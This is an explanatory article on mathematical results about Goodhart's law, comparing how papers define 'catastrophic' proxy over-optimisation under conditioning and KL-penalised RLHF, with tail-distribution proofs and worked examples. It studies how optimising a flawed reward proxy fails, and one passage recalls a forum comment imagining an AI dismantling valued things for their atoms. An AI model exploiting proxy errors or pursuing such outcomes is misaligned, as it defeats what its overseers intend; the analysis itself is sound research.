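# What "catastrophic" means in formal results on Goodhart's law

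## The mathematical model: a true utility, a proxy and an error

Goodhart's law, in its familiar form, says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the law to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the narrower claim that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

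Neither version of the law describes how bad the outcome gets. Several later papers make the law precise enough to prove theorems about it, and some call the outcome catastrophic. The best-known theorem of this kind is in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). Its model has few parts, and most of the confusion about the word "catastrophic" comes from overlooking one of them.

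### Utility, proxy, error and baseline

Suppose a foundation has money for one research project and a large pile of proposals. It wants to fund the project that would do the most good. Call that good the true utility, V. Nobody can read V off a proposal, so the foundation asks a reviewer to score each one on the same scale and goes by the score. The score is the proxy, U. The error, X, is the gap between the two:

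X = U − V, and therefore U = V + X.

A proposal worth 50 that gets a score of 65 has an error of 15. If the reviewer had scored it at 45, the error would be −5.

The equation is true by definition, since X is whatever makes it hold. The substantive assumptions are about how V and X vary, including how often the reviewer makes very large mistakes and whether those mistakes fall more on good proposals or on bad ones. Many of the theorems assume that X and V are independent, which here means that a project's worth gives no clue to how far the reviewer will misjudge it. This is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems not to hold in practice. Other papers use the same model with different letters. For instance, *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy.

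The base distribution is the spread of outcomes before anyone optimises anything. For the foundation, this is the pile of proposals as it arrived; for a language model, it is the texts the model produces before any training on a reward. The baseline is the average true utility under the base distribution, written E[V], where E stands for the expected (average) value. If the proposals in the pile are worth 40 on average, the baseline is 40, which is what the foundation could expect from picking a proposal at random. The gain is the expected true utility after optimisation minus the baseline, so if the foundation's chosen projects are worth 55 on average, its gain is 15.

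The proofs in *Catastrophic Goodhart* freely shift the values of V so that the baseline is 0, "without loss of generality". In the foundation's case, this means subtracting 40 from every value, which leaves every comparison between proposals unchanged. The shift is harmless in the proofs, but it makes the results easy to misread. When Kwa and colleagues write that V → 0 as optimisation increases, they mean that V approaches this baseline, which is 40 in the foundation's original units. They don't mean that the project is worthless or that all value has gone out of the world. Their formal statement for independent errors is easier to read correctly because it gives the limit as E[V], which leaves the baseline visible.

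### Two models of optimisation

"Optimising the proxy" could mean many things, and the theorems use two versions of it.

The simpler one is conditioning, which discards every outcome with U below a threshold t and picks at random among the rest. Raising t means optimising harder. The theorems concern what happens to E[V | U ≥ t], the average true utility of the remaining outcomes, as t goes to infinity. Kwa and colleagues suggest that conditioning could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions.

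Suppose the true utility of proposals follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, and the reviewer's error is also normal, independent of true utility, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. With a threshold of 70, about 17 proposals in 1,000 pass. Their average score is about 75, and their average true utility is about 57.5. Selection therefore raises average true utility by about 17.5, but the scores overstate it by about another 17.5. Because true utility and error have the same standard deviation, on average exactly half of a score's excess over 40 reflects higher true utility.

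The second version comes from the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a pre-trained base model, fit a reward function to the judgements of human annotators, and then train the model to produce text that earns a high reward. The reward function is the proxy. It is least reliable on text unlike anything the annotators saw, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model. A policy, π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, and π₀ is the policy of the base model. Training then looks for the π that maximises

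E[U(π)] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

The number β sets how strongly the formula penalises divergence, so a smaller β means more optimisation. In practice, developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. Like the threshold rule, the formula doesn't include true utility.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute KL(P‖Q), take each outcome, find the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability P and its old probability Q, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

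KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose a model has only two possible replies, a plain one that it gives 99% of the time and a joke that it gives 1% of the time. If training raises the joke to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. If the model jokes every time, the divergence is ln 100, about 4.61 nats. Doubling the joke from 1% to 2% gives only 0.004 nats, and dropping it altogether gives 0.01. The divergence is therefore much larger when a rare reply becomes common than when it disappears. If the base model never joked, any chance of a joke after training would make the divergence infinite. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online explanation of the same results, stresses how severely the divergence penalizes actions that the base policy never takes.

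The best policy under the penalty multiplies the base probability of each reply by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the joke has a reward of 1 and the plain reply a reward of 0, the model jokes 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. The joke's true utility determines whether this is an improvement.

KL divergence can also measure how far conditioning moves a distribution from the base. Keeping only a fraction p of the base distribution gives a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, so the foundation's rule of funding from the top 1.7% gives about 4.1 nats.

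### Heavy and light tails

Whether hard optimisation keeps increasing the true utility depends on how rare extreme errors are. The tail of a distribution is the probability of exceeding x, for large x. The faster the error's tail shrinks as x grows, the rarer extreme errors are.

*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines heavy tails by comparison with the exponential distribution, whose tail, e^(−μx), shrinks by the same factor with each further unit of x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential, meaning that for all μ > 0, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) is unbounded as x grows. All other distributions are light-tailed, including the exponential itself and the normal distribution, whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential's. The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, a power law with P(X >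 x) = (m/x)^α for x above a minimum value m.

The table gives the probability of exceeding x for a standard normal variable, an exponential variable with mean 1, and a Pareto variable with m = 1 and α = 2.

| x | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.0067 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000045 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0025 |

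An exponential variable that has passed 10 has a 37% chance of also passing 11, and the chance of going one unit further is the same at 100 or 1,000. For the normal variable, that chance is about 1 in 40,000 at 10 and keeps falling at higher values. For the Pareto variable, it rises with the value, from 83% at 10 to 98% at 100.

The definition of heavy-tailed concerns only the right tail. In the foundation's case, a heavy-tailed error therefore means that the reviewer occasionally overrates a proposal enormously, whether or not the reviewer also grossly underrates others. Nair and colleagues show that a variable X is heavy-tailed exactly when the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every s > 0. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty weights each output by e^(U/β). If the proxy U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, those weights have an infinite total for every β, so the formula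 does not give a policy.

The theorem about conditioning needs a slightly narrower class, the subexponential distributions. (The name refers to tails that decay more slowly than an exponential.) Take two independent draws X₁ and X₂ from the same distribution. The distribution is subexponential if

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

The 2 appears because the sum is large about as often as one draw or the other is large by itself. Cases in which two middling draws add up to a large sum are negligibly rare by comparison. Pareto and lognormal distributions have this property, and so do distributions whose tails behave like e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1.

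For the Pareto variable in the table, the chance that a single draw exceeds 100 is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the sum of two draws exceeds 100 is about 2.09 in 10,000, so the ratio of the two probabilities is already close to its limit of 2. In roughly 96% of the cases where the sum exceeds 100, one of the draws exceeds 100 on its own. It is more than a thousand times less likely that both draws exceed 50 than that one of them exceeds 100. With two exponential variables, by contrast, a single draw exceeds 20 in fewer than one in ten of the cases where the sum does. With two normal variables, a large total is by far most likely to come from two roughly equal draws. For example, the combination (3, 3) has about 8,000 times the probability density of (6, 0).

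In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman illustrates the contrast with a class of 50 students. If their heights add up to an unusually large 300 feet, many of them are probably a bit over six feet tall. If their Instagram followers add up to 1,025,000, one of them is probably a celebrity with about a million followers. He calls the first pattern the conspiracy principle and the second the catastrophe principle. In probability theory, then, "catastrophe" refers only to how a large total arises and doesn't imply harm.

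The proxy is also a sum, U = V + X. When the foundation requires an extremely high score, the tails of V and X determine how much each contributes to it. If both are normal, each contributes a share, as in the example with the threshold of 70. If the error is subexponential and true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, an extremely high score nearly always comes from one very large error on a proposal of ordinary quality.

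### Noise in the measure or a change in the relation

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect. The causal kind requires somebody to intervene in the system, and the adversarial kind requires somebody to work against the person using the measure. The other two can arise from selection alone.

U = V + X describes regressional Goodhart when the error X is independent noise. Selecting for a high score favors both true worth and lucky error, so the selected outcomes turn out worse than their scores. In the simple model in "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", the proxy is the goal plus normal noise, and a regulator permits only states in which the proxy exceeds a threshold, which amounts to conditioning on a high proxy value. The paper regards this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. With normal noise the effect is also fairly mild, because the selected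 outcomes are still better than average. Kwa and colleagues keep the same structure but let the noise have a heavy tail.

In the extremal kind, selection pushes the system into a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. An engineer who has learned on ordinary days how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from storms. A simplified formula can fail in a similar way if the terms it leaves out are too small to notice in the observed range but grow large beyond it. The foundation would have this problem if its reviewer rewarded ambition, and the more ambitious of the ordinary proposals were worth more but the most ambitious proposals of all were impossible to carry out. One can still write U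 = V + X, but X is no longer independent of V. The highest scores may now go to the worst projects, which independent noise could never cause on average.

The distinction matters because people who talk about AI catastrophe usually mean something like the extremal kind, while the best-known theorem about conditioning concerns the regressional kind. Under its assumptions, the expected true utility returns to the baseline as the threshold rises without limit. With the most demanding standard imaginable, the foundation funds projects worth 40 on average, the same as if it had picked them at random. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic, even though the foundation only ends up back where it started.

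## Different results that authors call catastrophic

Authors also call outcomes other than a return to the baseline catastrophic. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) uses the word for a worst case in which expected true utility falls to minus infinity. Papers from 2025 and 2026 add further meanings, and authors also disagree about milder words such as "weak" and "strong".

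### What each term asserts

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" goes back to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post of May 2023 by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, where it already means a return to the baseline. Kwa and colleagues keep this meaning in their 2024 paper, though their wording varies. In the abstract, they apply the name to policies that earn arbitrarily high reward with "no more utility than the base model", which would include policies that do worse than that model. In the introduction, they apply it to policies with unlimited proxy reward and a vanishing KL divergence, whose true utility is "undetermined". Their theorem about conditioning is not ambiguous in this way.

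El-Mhamdi and Hoang also model optimisation as conditioning, and look at the correlation between proxy and true utility among the outcomes that pass the threshold. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. They call it infinite Goodhart if expected true utility goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort outcomes into four classes, mostly by where expected true utility ends up. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on both of these papers to argue that developers should limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. They reserve "catastrophic" for a fall to minus infinity.

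Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives expected human value to its infimum, the lowest level that any state of the world has or comes arbitrarily close to. This must happen for every starting distribution and every optimisation method that meets their definition. Their graded version, "η-catastrophic", only requires human value to end up at or below some level η. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than the value available before anyone deploys the AI.

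The table uses one notation for all these definitions. "Correlation" means the correlation between U and V among outcomes with U ≥ t, and the arrows show what happens as optimisation increases without limit.

| Source | Term | Formal condition | Position relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* | Catastrophic | E[V given U ≥ t] → E[V] | At the baseline |
| Kwa and colleagues | Catastrophic | The same limit for conditioning; under a KL penalty, very high E[U] with E[V] no higher than the base policy's | At the baseline, or no higher |
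| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Weak | Correlation near zero | Not fixed; above it in their examples |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Strong | Correlation negative | Not fixed; can return to it |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Infinite | E[V given U ≥ t] → −∞ | Below it without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | None | Correlation stays positive, and E[V given U ≥ t] → the maximum of V | Above it |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Benign | Correlation → 0, and E[V given U ≥ t] → the maximum of V | Above it |
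| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Weak | E[V given U ≥ t] stays below some level short of the maximum | Not fixed |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Strong | E[V given U ≥ t] → the minimum of V | Below it, at the worst possible value |
| Maier and colleagues | Strong | Correlation negative and E[V given U ≥ t] falling | Not fixed |
| Maier and colleagues | Catastrophic | E[V given U ≥ t] → −∞ | Below it without limit |
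| Cross and colleagues | η-catastrophic | E[V] ends at or below η | Not fixed |
| Cross and colleagues | Catastrophic | E[V] → the infimum of V | Below it, at the worst possible value |
| Marklund and colleagues | Catastrophic | E[V] below the safety threshold | Below the value before deployment |

A single theorem can therefore get several labels. When the error is independent and heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite the same paper for this combination of tails but list it as "weak Goodhart". The result would not count as catastrophic under either of the two definitions from 2026, because the system only returns the world to its value before deployment. That value is not the lowest possible, and it is not below a threshold set at or under it.

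The graded definition of Cross and colleagues can apply even to an improvement. Suppose the foundation's proposals are worth 40 on average and the best one is worth 80. If the proxy ranks a proposal worth 60 above all others, unlimited optimisation selects it. The proxy is then 60-catastrophic, although the foundation has gained 20 compared with picking at random. Here η is the value of the selected proposal, which is 20 short of the best, and only a low η indicates a bad outcome.

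The four classes of Majka and El-Mhamdi also overlap. Every "strong" case meets the condition for "weak", because if expected true utility falls to its minimum, it stays below some level short of the maximum.

### Correlation and value are different tests

El-Mhamdi and Hoang define "weak" and "strong" by a correlation, whereas most of the other terms concern the expected value of V. These two criteria can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case.

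The clearest example has a normal true utility and a normal error. Measure both from their means, let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, and keep only outcomes with U above t. For large t, Majka and El-Mhamdi obtain

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Corr(U, V | U > t) ≈ (1/t) · (a + c) · √(a + b + 2c) / √(ab − c²).

They assume for the expected value that V varies more than X, which guarantees that a + c is positive. If the error is independent, c is zero and the expected value simplifies to t · a/(a + b), which grows for any variances. So as t increases, expected true utility rises in proportion to t while the correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. (The correlation never actually reaches zero, so the case also meets their condition for "no Goodhart".)

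El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already proved the result about the correlation for independent errors, in terms of the fraction α of outcomes that pass:

ρ_α ≈ 1 / (ε · √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

Here ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true utility. The square root is roughly how many standard deviations the threshold is above the mean, and it grows very slowly as α shrinks. They estimate that the correlation stays usefully positive as long as α is larger than about e^(−1/(2ε²)). If ε is 0.1, that limit is about 2 in 10²², a far stricter selection than any foundation could make.

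In the foundation's example with normal true utility and normal error, where both standard deviations are 10, raising the threshold has these effects:

| Minimum score | Share that passes | Average true utility | Correlation of score and true utility among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 40 | 0.71 |
| 70 | 1.7% | 57.5 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 11 in a million | 71.5 | 0.20 |
| 140 | Under 1 in a trillion | 91.0 | 0.13 |

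The correlation falls because the scores that pass a high threshold lie close together. Above 140, the standard deviation is only about 1.9 points for the scores but about 7.1 for the true utility of the same proposals. Such small differences in score are a poor guide to which of these proposals is better. The proposals are still far better, on average, than the ones the foundation started with. Every increase in the threshold has improved the result, although someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the score had become nearly useless.

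The opposite mistake is possible with a heavy-tailed error. In another example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, true utility is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the baseline is 0.5, and the independent error follows a power law. Let the error's density fall as x^(−3.5) above some minimum no larger than 0.1. Among outcomes of true utility v that pass a threshold t, the average score is then

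t + (t − v)/1.5,

provided t is at least 1.1. At t = 2, outcomes worth 0 have an average score of 3.33, and outcomes worth 1 have an average score of 2.67. A worthless outcome needs an error of at least 2 to pass, whereas a perfect one needs an error of only 1. Under a power law, the larger the error has to be, the further it tends to overshoot. Higher scores therefore go with lower true utility, and the correlation is negative.

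That makes this a case of "strong" Goodhart, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe as harmful. But the average true utility of everything that passes at t = 2 is 0.64, still better than the baseline. It is 0.88 at a threshold of 1.1, 0.52 at a threshold of 11, and approaches 0.5 from above as the threshold rises. Selecting harder is harmful here in that it gives up part of an earlier gain, but the foundation does not do worse at any threshold than it would by picking at random.

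A negative correlation thus mainly indicates that further optimisation may do harm. Raising the threshold slightly removes the lowest-scoring outcomes, and if these were better than the rest, the average falls. Whether optimisation has done more harm than good overall depends on how that average compares with the baseline.

### How "strong" changed its meaning

The power-law example and Kwa and colleagues' theorem have the same limit, the baseline. So in 2024 the same limit could be described as "strong" in one paper and "catastrophic" in another.

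A year later, Majka and El-Mhamdi, who is an author of both papers, defined "strong" as a fall in expected true utility to the minimum of V. The power-law example doesn't meet this definition, because its expected true utility tends to 0.5 and the minimum is 0. In their text, however, they describe a decrease in expected true utility as the same "strong" case as in the earlier paper, even though their formal definition requires a decrease to the minimum.

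Maier and colleagues return to a meaning closer to the 2024 one, a negative correlation together with a falling expected value, and add that the strong regime "can additionally be catastrophic". They consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. Even if they are right, a strong regime need not fall below the baseline, since the power-law example fits their description of "strong" and never does. The result about minus infinity comes from a different construction, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in which the error has a heavier tail when the outcome is worse. One would have to argue for that dependence separately.

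Authors also differ in what they mean by "benign". Maier and colleagues use it for cases where the true utility has a heavier tail than the error, so that optimisation remains useful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation tends to 1 in such cases when both follow power laws. Majka and El-Mhamdi, who introduced the term "benign", require the correlation to tend to 0.

### What "tends to zero" refers to

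A limit of zero can mean different things. In Kwa and colleagues' V → 0, zero is the baseline, because they set the mean of true utility to 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi also have an example in which expected true utility tends to 0, which relies on a dependent error. There, zero is the worst possible value, because true utility follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0. If they had shifted the mean to 0 as Kwa and colleagues do, the limit would be −1.

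They nevertheless present their result as covering an earlier finding by El-Mhamdi and Hoang that a heavy-tailed error makes the expected goal tend to 0. But the earlier paper's examples with independent errors do not show this. In the power-law example above, the expected goal tends to 0.5, and only the correlation tends to 0.

### The objection to the name

A reader of the 2023 forum post objected to the word "catastrophic", which they would reserve for outcomes much worse than average, such as an AI taking apart the things people value to use their atoms for something else. The reader thought that ending up where one started is not very bad, apart from the resources spent on optimising. They also worried that the name could backfire, because a company such as OpenAI might take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless and go ahead at full speed.

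Kwa replied that he and his co-author had considered this connotation but had not found a better name. They meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", an established term in machine learning, not to suggest a global catastrophe. Catastrophic forgetting happens when a neural network learns one task, then trains on another and ends up doing the first about as badly as if it were guessing, but not much worse. Kwa added that true utility cannot end up below the baseline when the error is independent, and that the baseline may itself be bad.

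The comparison fits the result fairly well. In the power-law example, moderate selection raises average true utility from 0.5 to 0.88, and extreme selection loses nearly all of that improvement. The loss is large relative to what moderate selection could have achieved, but there is no loss relative to the baseline.

Still, the name can mislead readers who don't know the machine-learning term. When Kwa and colleagues introduce the name in their 2024 paper, they explain it only by reference to Goodhart's law. They do say that the end result is "no better than not optimizing at all", so a careful reader can work out the meaning. Someone who sees only the title, or a citation beside papers that use "catastrophic" for the worst possible value, probably won't. "Zero-gain limit" would be a more accurate name.

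The reassuring reading that the commenter feared would also be a mistake, because it ignores the assumption that the error is independent of true utility. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* ends with two exercises. The first is to prove that, with an independent error, optimisation never produces a plan that is worse than random on average. The second is to find an example in which the error depends on true utility and the optimised plan is worse than random, even though the evaluator is unbiased.

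## Why the gain falls to zero but not below it when the error is independent

If the error is independent of true utility, selecting on the proxy never does worse on average than picking at random. If the error also has a heavy enough tail, extremely strict selection does no better than random picking. Both results follow from how a threshold changes the mix of outcomes.

### How a threshold reweights outcomes

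An outcome with true utility v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. When the error is independent of V, this happens with probability P(X ≥ t − v). Among the outcomes that pass, each value of v therefore appears in proportion to its original frequency multiplied by that probability:

E[V | U ≥ t] = E[V · w(V)] / E[w(V)], where w(v) = P(X ≥ t − v).

The function w gives each level of true utility a weight, and only the ratios between the weights affect the average true utility. If all the weights were equal, the threshold would remove the same fraction of good outcomes as bad ones, and the average would stay at the baseline.

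Suppose the true utility V is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the baseline is 0. Let the error follow the Pareto distribution with P(X ≥ x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1. This error is always positive and averages 2, so every score is too high, but that doesn't affect the argument. At a threshold of 2, a good outcome always passes, because the error is always at least 1. A bad outcome passes only if the error is at least 3, which has probability 1/9. Nine-tenths of the outcomes that pass are therefore good, and the average true utility of all that pass is 0.8.

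At a threshold of 10, a good outcome needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 11. The probabilities are 1/81 and 1/121, so about 60% of the outcomes that pass are good. At a threshold of 100, the required errors are 99 and 101, which are almost equally likely, and only 51% of the outcomes that pass are good. For any t ≥ 2,

E[V | U ≥ t] = [(t + 1)² − (t − 1)²] / [(t + 1)² + (t − 1)²] = 2t / (t² + 1).

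This equals 0.8 at t = 2, about 0.20 at t = 10 and 0.02 at t = 100. Good outcomes always need 2 units less error, but when the error follows a power law, this difference matters less and less as the required error grows.

### A short proof when true utility is bounded

The same thing happens with any subexponential error, as long as V is bounded. Every subexponential distribution has the property that, for each fixed v,

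P(X ≥ t − v) / P(X ≥ t) → 1 as t → ∞.

Probabilists call a distribution with this property long-tailed. If V always lies between −B and B, then every weight w(v) lies between P(X ≥ t + B) and P(X ≥ t − B), because w(v) never decreases as v grows. Both bounds, divided by P(X ≥ t), tend to 1, so every weight divided by P(X ≥ t) does too. In the limit all values of V are weighted equally, and E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V].

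By this argument, the whole distribution of V, not only its mean, returns to the base distribution as the threshold rises. In the example, bad outcomes make up 50% of the base distribution, but 10% of what passes at a threshold of 2, 40% at 10 and 49% at 100. A foundation with an extreme threshold and this kind of reviewer would fund the same proportions of brilliant, mediocre and harmful projects as if it chose proposals at random.

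This proof requires the error's tail to be smooth as well as heavy. Suppose the error can only be 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probability 2/3ⁿ of being 2ⁿ. Its tail shrinks roughly like a power law, but in steps. To pass a threshold of 1,024, a good outcome needs an error of at least 1,023, which means 1,024 or more. A bad outcome needs at least 1,025, which means 2,048 or more and is a third as likely. The average true utility of what passes is 0.5. At a threshold of 1,026, both kinds of outcome need an error of 2,048 or more, and the average is 0. As the threshold rises, the average keeps moving between 0.5 and 0 and does not converge. Requiring the error to be subexponential rules out steps like these.

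### Theorem 5: when true utility is unbounded

If V has no maximum, the short proof fails. At every threshold there are some outcomes so good that they pass with hardly any error, and their weights are enormous compared with P(X ≥ t). Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues deals with this case. It has four conditions:

- X and V are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

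Under these conditions, E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V], so the gain falls to zero. The error doesn't need a mean of zero, or even a finite mean. The proof assumes for convenience that V has a probability density f, but Kwa and colleagues suspect that this assumption is unnecessary.

The proof starts by dividing every weight by P(X > t), which gives

Q(v) = P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

An outcome with v = 0 then has a weight of exactly 1. E[V | U ≥ t] is the ratio of ∫ v f(v) Q(v) dv to ∫ f(v) Q(v) dv, so it is enough to show that the first integral tends to E[V] and the second tends to 1. The proof splits the values of v into four regions, with boundaries at −h(t), h(t) and t − h(t). The function h has to grow without limit, but slowly enough that Q stays close to 1 everywhere between −h(t) and h(t). For the Pareto error in the example, h(t) = √t works, which puts the boundaries at −100, 100 and 9,900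 when t = 10,000.

Very bad outcomes, with v below −h(t), need an error larger than t, so their weights are less than 1. Because V has a finite mean, these outcomes contribute less and less to the average as h(t) grows, even before selection, and selection reduces their contribution further.

For ordinary outcomes, between −h(t) and h(t), the weights are nearly equal. With the Pareto error and t = 10,000, they range from 0.98 to 1.02. Selection therefore leaves the distribution of V within this region almost unchanged. As t grows, the region expands to include nearly all of the base distribution, so the region's contribution tends to E[V].

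When v is between h(t) and t − h(t), the outcome is good but still needs a sizeable error to pass. Two middling draws must then add up to a large sum, which is negligibly rare when the error is subexponential. Since v can be almost as large as t in this region, the proof must also show that the probability of such outcomes is negligible even after it is multiplied by t, and the condition on the tails ensures this. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a change in behaviour at c = 1 if both tails shrink roughly like e^(−x^c). A very high score comes almost entirely from V or almost entirely from X when c is below 1, but typically comes from some of each when c is above 1.

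The last region contains exceptional outcomes, with v above t − h(t), which pass almost entirely on merit. Their weights can be as large as 1/P(X > t), so their contribution is small only if such outcomes are rare enough. Up to a small shift in the boundary, the contribution is at most

[t · P(V > t) + ∫ P(V > v) dv] / P(X > t),

where the integral runs from t to infinity. The condition on the tails makes both terms negligible. The forum post has an animation of a case in which V's tail shrinks like e^(−v^0.8) and the error's density like e^(−2√x). The exceptional outcomes appear there as a separate spike near v = t, which shrinks as the threshold rises to 150.

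### Why the condition on the tails matters

The conclusion can fail without the condition with p > 1. If P(V > t) shrinks as t^(−a) and P(X > t) as t^(−b), the condition requires a to be greater than b + 1, so it isn't enough for the error's tail to be heavier than V's.

For instance, let the value and the error both follow Pareto distributions with a minimum of 1, where b = 2 and a = 2.5. The average value before selection is then about 1.7. At a threshold of 10,000, roughly 99% of the outcomes that pass do so because of a huge error, and their average value is also about 1.7. The other 1% pass because their value is high, and they average nearly 17,000. The overall average is therefore about 170. At a threshold of a million, only 0.1% of the outcomes that pass do so because of a high value, but the overall average rises to about 1,700.

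As the threshold rises, the distribution of true utility V among selected outcomes returns to the base distribution, and the chance that a selected outcome is exceptional tends to zero. Yet the mean of V tends to infinity. A foundation that selected projects this way would nearly always fund an ordinary one, but its rare exceptions would be valuable enough to raise the average without limit as the threshold rose. Someone who checked a few dozen of its projects would probably conclude that the scores were useless.

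### Theorem 6: when the error has a light enough tail

Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 6 gives the opposite result. It again assumes that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean. The other two conditions are that V has no upper bound and that

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

This means that, for large errors, each additional unit of error is less likely than the last. A normally distributed error satisfies this condition. The conclusion is that E[V | X + V > t] → ∞.

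The proof picks any level c and compares outcomes worth less than c with outcomes worth more than c + 1. An outcome in the lower group needs an error above t − c to pass, whereas for the upper group an error above t − c − 1 is always enough. Let p be the share of the base distribution that is worth more than c + 1, which is positive because V has no upper bound. Among the outcomes that pass, the ratio of the lower group to the upper group is at most

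[P(X > t − c) / P(X > t − c − 1)] · (1/p),

and this tends to zero. The lower group's average also can't fall below what it was before selection, because within that group, too, better outcomes pass more easily. So the lower group becomes a vanishing fraction of what passes without becoming any worse, and the overall average eventually exceeds c. Since c was arbitrary, the average grows without limit.

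The theorem requires V to have no upper bound but makes no assumption about how heavy its upper tail is. Very good outcomes can therefore be far rarer than very large errors.

An exponential error is light-tailed, but neither theorem applies to it. If X is exponential with rate λ, then P(X ≥ t − v) = e^(−λt) · e^(λv) as long as t is at least v. Raising the threshold multiplies all these weights by the same factor, so it makes selection stricter without changing the mix of outcomes that pass. When V is +1 or −1, the result for every t ≥ 1 is

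E[V | U ≥ t] = (e^λ − e^(−λ)) / (e^λ + e^(−λ)) = tanh λ.

This is 0.76 when λ = 1 but only 0.10 when λ = 0.1, which means an average error of 10. Average true utility can also level off when true utility is unbounded. If the worth of the foundation's proposals is normally distributed with mean 40 and standard deviation 10, and the errors are exponential with mean 10, the average worth of the funded projects approaches 50 and goes no higher. So conditioning doesn't always increase average true utility without limit, even when the error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their result for this model needs a slightly stronger assumption.

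The next table gives the average true utility for three kinds of error when V is +1 or −1. The normal error has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Threshold | Power-law error, P(X ≥ x) = 1/x² | Exponential error, λ = 1 | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

With a normal error, the average tends to 1, the best value V can take in this example. At a threshold of 10, a bad outcome is already hundreds of millions of times less likely to pass than a good one.

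### Why the average cannot fall below the baseline

None of the averages in the table is negative, and the same would be true for any other independent error. A better outcome can pass with a smaller error, so it gets at least as much weight in the average as a worse one.

To prove it, subtract the baseline from the formula for the conditional average. The gain is

E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V] = Cov(V, w(V)) / E[w(V)].

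The denominator is the probability of passing, which is positive. For the numerator, take two independent draws V₁ and V₂ from the base distribution and consider the product

(V₁ − V₂) · (w(V₁) − w(V₂)).

The better of the two draws, V₁ and V₂, has at least as much weight as the other, so the two factors never have opposite signs and their product is at least zero. The average of this product is twice the covariance of V and w(V), so the covariance, and with it the gain, is at least zero.

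The same argument works for probabilities. Pick any level c and replace V with a variable that is 1 when V exceeds c and 0 otherwise. This variable also never decreases as V grows, so the proof carries over and gives

P(V ≤ c | U ≥ t) ≤ P(V ≤ c).

Selection therefore can't increase the chance of an outcome at or below any given level. Statisticians say that the distribution after selection stochastically dominates the base distribution. If 3% of the proposals in the foundation's pile would do serious harm, a selected proposal has at most a 3% chance of doing serious harm at any threshold.

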